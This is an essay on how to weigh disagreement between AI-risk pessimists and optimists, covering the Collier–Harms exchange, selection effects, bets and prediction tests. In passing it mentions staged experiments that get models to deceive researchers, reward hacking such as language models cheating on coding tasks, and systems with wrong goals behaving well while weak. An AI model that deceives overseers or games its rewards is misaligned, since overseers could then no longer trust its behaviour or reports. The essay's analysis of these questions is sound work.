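The reader also complained that when researchers get a model to deceive them, critics dismiss the experiment as artificial. That complaint seems fair. An artificial experiment can show that models are able to deceive people, though not how often they would in ordinary use. Optimists who ask for examples and then reject every staged one make their position hard to test.

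### The charge that pessimists never revised their views

Collier makes a different complaint in *More Was Possible*, a 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. She says Yudkowsky developed most of his main story about AI between 2005 and 2008, when he imagined systems that programmers wrote by hand and was sceptical of neural networks. He has since admitted that this was a mistake, and he and Soares now discuss neural networks at length, but their conclusions are the same as before. She calls their thesis "selectively permeable to evidence" because they cite facts about current AI that support it and rely on pure reasoning when the facts don't.

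Her clearest example is the book's claim that developers grow AI systems rather than craft them, and so can't put human values in by hand. She says Yudkowsky also expected alien values in 2006, when he thought people would craft AI. His reason then was that a system's values would change drastically as it improved itself. She adds that growing AI from human writing might make its values more human, which would count against his conclusion.

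Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that he remembers the old argument differently. As he recalls it, the argument was that nobody knew how to write down the right values or design a process that would arrive at them. If he is right, the argument covers both kinds of AI, and Yudkowsky had less reason to change his mind when the technology changed. People could settle this by rereading what Yudkowsky wrote in 2006, without deciding how dangerous AI is.

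But if, as Harms replies, the pessimists' case never depended on how developers build AI, then the fact that they grow it can't add much support. He says the book discusses current systems partly because readers know them and partly because they show how little developers understand. The second reason treats these systems as evidence, so pessimists who use it should also give weight to progress in understanding and controlling them.

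Harms and Collier also disagree about research on present systems. Collier took Yudkowsky and Soares to think it can teach us nothing about superintelligence. Harms says they think it is insufficient, not irrelevant. He compares the problem to deflecting an asteroid that astronomers have only just noticed, where experience with spacecraft would help but there would be only one real attempt. This is a good reply to the charge that pessimists ignore current research. But it leaves open how far short the research will fall, and near-certainty of catastrophe depends on that.

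Collier conceded in her answer that she had overstated the role of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. She still thinks the book's argument depends on some radical break between present and future systems, because the book claims that every current method will fail, not just that it might. She would agree that the chance of everyone dying is unacceptably high. So she isn't an optimist, and someone could accept all of her criticism and still be very worried.

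Optimists can't discount pessimists for failing to listen to their critics. Harms wrote a long response to Collier and another to a blogger who had criticised the book, whom Harms called smart and "clearly engaging in good faith". Yudkowsky replied to Pope, and S.K. answered Barnett and colleagues almost paragraph by paragraph. Yudkowsky has also changed his views substantially. Collier recounts that Yudkowsky founded MIRI's forerunner in 2000 to build a superintelligence, and later became worried about the danger. But this happened long before modern language models existed, and he made early errors about how AI would develop, so it is unclear whether he would notice evidence that the danger was smaller than he thought.

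In an earlier dispute, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* asked whether Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger should become more hopeful because GPT-4 follows instructions and moral constraints fairly well. The post opens by denying that MIRI ever thought AI would fail to understand human values. If pessimists always expected AI to understand human values, GPT-4's understanding gives them no reason to become more hopeful, since a system could understand what people want without wanting it too. GPT-4 also tends to act on those values, which is better evidence, but the two sides still disagree about whether a far more capable system would do the same.

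### How the field selects arguments and people

An optimist could explain the pessimists' confidence by how their community works. Suppose 90 researchers look for ways AI could go wrong and ten look for reasons it might go well, and each finds two plausible arguments a year. After five years, Nadia can read 900 arguments for danger and 100 for safety. This imbalance comes from how many researchers worked on each side. She would find it whether or not catastrophe was likely, so she can't use it to estimate the risk.

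A long list of arguments on one side isn't always a sign of bias, since there are far more good arguments that the Earth is round than that it is flat. To tell whether bias explains the imbalance, Nadia would have to compare how much each group found with how hard it looked. Safety researchers also have good reason to concentrate on danger, just as a bridge inspector has good reason to look for cracks. Their list of possible dangers helps people working to prevent a catastrophe, but it doesn't give the probability of one.

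The same thing can happen to people. Imagine 100 alignment researchers, half of them pessimists and half optimists. Each year 5% of the pessimists leave, along with 20% of the optimists, who see less point in the work. If nobody new joins, about 85% of those left after ten years will be pessimists, although nobody has changed their mind. A newcomer might wrongly conclude that the researchers had gradually discovered how bad the problem was.

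Reversing the rates can model an AI company, where alarmed employees may be the ones more likely to leave, as Coxon did in 2026. If 20% of them leave each year, about 85% of the remaining staff will be calm after ten years. People who expect AI to kill everyone may also be reluctant to apply. But companies hire safety researchers too, and some alarmed people stay because they hope to make the technology safer, so the real imbalance could be much smaller. The figures are invented, and departure rates may differ greatly between the two groups.

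Selection affects alignment researchers and industry researchers differently. Alignment researchers spend their working lives on catastrophe, so selection among them produces many arguments for one side. Most industry researchers work on making systems more useful, so selection among them produces many calm people who may have given catastrophe little thought. Academics who chose machine learning before catastrophe became a common topic are less selected than either group, but many of them don't know the pessimists' arguments well. A survey is therefore likely to rely either on people selected for their views or on people who haven't studied the question closely.

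Selection weakens the evidence from a headcount, but we can't infer from it whether any particular person is wrong. A pessimist who stayed in the field because she was worried may have been right to worry. Owen can cite selection as a reason to give less weight to the number of alignment researchers who agree with Nadia, but he still has to answer her arguments.

### When each side finds the other absurd

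Barnett and colleagues compare Yudkowsky and Soares's methods to theology, and Collier quotes Yudkowsky and Soares comparing more hopeful researchers to alchemists. Each side may find the other's view too strange to deserve much weight.

Sometimes an opinion seems so absurd that you have good reason to discount it. Elga says that if a trusted weather forecaster announced that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, he would conclude that she was crazy. But that reason can disappear if the other person finds your answer just as absurd, as in his example of the restaurant bill of $28 or $280.

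Suppose you and a friend make wild slips equally often. Someone who has the right answer finds a wildly wrong one absurd 90% of the time. Someone who has slipped usually sees the mistake on hearing the right answer, and finds that answer absurd only 10% of the time. If you find your friend's $280 absurd, the odds are 90 to 10 that you are right, so you should be 90% confident. If you then learn that your friend finds your $28 equally absurd, your confidence should go back to 50%, because one of you has slipped without noticing and it is as likely to be you as your friend.

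For AI risk, finding the other side's view absurd is weak evidence against it, even before the other side reports the same reaction. People who are wrong about something as large as the future of AI may find the truth almost as absurd as everyone else finds their error, whereas people who are wrong about a bill usually see it when they hear the right answer. Suppose mistaken people found the correct view absurd 80% of the time, and people who were right found the mistaken view absurd 90% of the time. Nadia's reaction to Owen's 5% would then raise her confidence that she was right only from 50% to 53%, and learning that he found her 95% just as absurd would return it to 50%.

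### What might break the tie

Nadia and Owen could test how well they understand each other's views. Each would write the strongest case for the other's view, and judges would try to tell these imitations from essays by people who held it. If the judges couldn't recognise Owen's imitation but spotted Nadia's every time, she would have a reason, independent of who was right about AI, to think he understood her side better than she understood his.

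The exchange between Collier and Harms shows why a test of understanding is worth doing. Both had read the same short book, but they disagreed about whether an intelligence explosion was essential to its argument. When Collier later summarised the book's fictional takeover story, another reader said that nearly every sentence of her summary was false. A test would catch such problems early, but someone could pass it by imitating a view perfectly and still misjudge how likely the view is to be true.

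Predictions registered in advance would be better evidence of accuracy. Pessimists sometimes reply that an outcome can be easier to predict than the steps leading to it. Most people can predict that a strong chess program will beat an amateur, but not which moves it will make. But a theory that predicts an outcome usually predicts some earlier events too. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will be next month. Someone who is 95% confident about where AI leads should be able to name some earlier results that optimists would not expect, even if they can't predict the date of every advance.

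The predictions also have to be ones the two sides disagree about. Some people credit Yudkowsky and MIRI with foreseeing how language models misbehave. A reader of the Mechanize essay replied that researchers had known for years that systems exploit badly designed rewards. In a 1998 paper, a simulated cyclist earned rewards for riding towards its goal and no penalty for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles. So when a language model cheats on a coding task, that confirms something people on both sides already knew.

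Even good questions might take years to settle the matter. Suppose Nadia's theory gives each predicted result a 60% chance and Owen's gives it 40%. Starting from even odds, they would need eight more hits than misses to become 95% confident in her theory. If her theory were correct, this would take about 40 questions on average. They would then know whose theory better predicted the behaviour of systems that people can test. That would be useful, but they still wouldn't know what a superintelligence would do.

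Bets give people a reason to be careful, but bets about catastrophe are hard to design. A reader of the essay who put the chance of human extinction this century well below 1% offered to bet with a more worried reader, who replied that winnings would be worthless after AI had transformed the world. The sceptic would therefore have to pay first. They discussed a bet in which the sceptic would pay $1,000 and, if they won, get back twice as much at the end of 2034, adjusted for global stock market growth. They had not agreed on final terms. If money would be worthless after the transformation, the worried reader should accept only if the chance of the transformation coming by then is over 50%. But either extinction or enormous abundance might make money worthless, so the bet would mainly test how soon AI changes the world.

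The last possibility is a neutral judge. Harms offered a bet and a survey of alignment researchers on whether developers had solved alignment for present language models. Alignment researchers know the subject, but an optimist could object that worried people are more likely to stay in that field. A survey of company researchers would face the opposite objection. Each side could instead strike names from a list, as lawyers do when choosing a jury, until only people acceptable to both were left. Those people would need months to learn the arguments and might take sides as they did. They would be more useful for settling narrow questions, such as whether Owen had answered Nadia's objection or changed the subject, than for estimating the probability of extinction.

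### Bias in judging who is a peer

Betts (2023), in *Epistemic Peers, Disagreement, and Biased Judgment*, extends King's argument that acknowledged peers are rare. Betts argues that even two people who met the conditions for being peers should not be confident that they had recognised it, because unconscious biases distort how people assess their own abilities and other people's. People can't find these biases by introspection, so sincerely trying to be fair is not enough.

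One bias he considers is the halo effect, in which a person's good qualities improve our opinion of their unrelated ones. LeCun's Turing Award may make people trust his views on politics and safety engineering more than they should. In the horns effect, a person's bad qualities lower our opinion of their unrelated ones. One reader of the Mechanize essay said it was nearly impossible to engage with Yudkowsky and Soares without getting angry, because they were so insulting. Their manner doesn't affect whether training will give AI systems the intended goals, but a reader who feels insulted may still rate their judgment lower.

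Betts also discusses confirmation bias in the use of track records, which makes it harder to settle who is the better judge by comparing them. Owen will easily remember Yudkowsky's failed predictions about nanotechnology, while Nadia will remember the optimists who underestimated AI progress. Each list could be accurate and still mislead. Registering predictions in advance helps because it stops people from choosing afterwards which ones to count. Having someone rate arguments before learning who wrote them would also help.

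Betts concludes that people in real disputes would do better to look for advice outside the literature on peers. That seems too strong, at least if it is taken as a reason to ignore dissent. The biases that make Nadia unsure whether Owen is her equal also make her unsure whether he is her inferior. If she tends to overrate her own abilities, correcting for that would move her towards his view. Because of this bias, she has more reason to distrust a low rating of Owen that lets her keep her opinion than a higher one that would require her to change it.

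### Which charges cancel out

Each side can call the other's view absurd, so that charge gives neither an advantage. The charge that the other side would keep its opinion whatever happened applies almost equally to both. Pessimists expect weak systems to behave well even if they have the wrong goals, and optimists expect them to behave well because developers correct their faults. Both groups could therefore keep their opinions as long as systems behaved well, until one group turned out to be disastrously wrong.

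Ignorance is less evenly split between the two sides. Many AI researchers have never studied the pessimists' main arguments, while pessimists who write about language models have at least seen how the models behave. Pessimists therefore have a fair reason to discount Clara, the optimist who has not read the arguments, but that reason does not apply to Pope or Owen.

Reliance on untested theory is a stronger objection to pessimists than to optimists. Barnett and colleagues can point out that developers made language models much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, finding faults and fixing them. Pessimists' claims about what a superintelligence would want have no comparable record. This is a reason to give more weight to optimists' predictions about how the next few models will behave. The reason weakens as systems become harder to correct, because all the successes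 so far came from systems that developers could still change.

Even if each side could make the same charge against the other, that would not show that they are equally reliable. Two witnesses can accuse each other of lying when only one of them is. If Nadia knows too little theory and Owen too little about experiments, one of these gaps may do far more harm than the other, and nobody has measured which. But because the charge applies to both of them, neither can use it as a reason to prefer their own judgment.

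It also doesn't follow that the truth lies halfway between Nadia's and Owen's estimates. If both charges are correct, both are poor judges, and the average of their estimates would be unreliable too. It would be better to start again from evidence that doesn't depend on trusting either of them.
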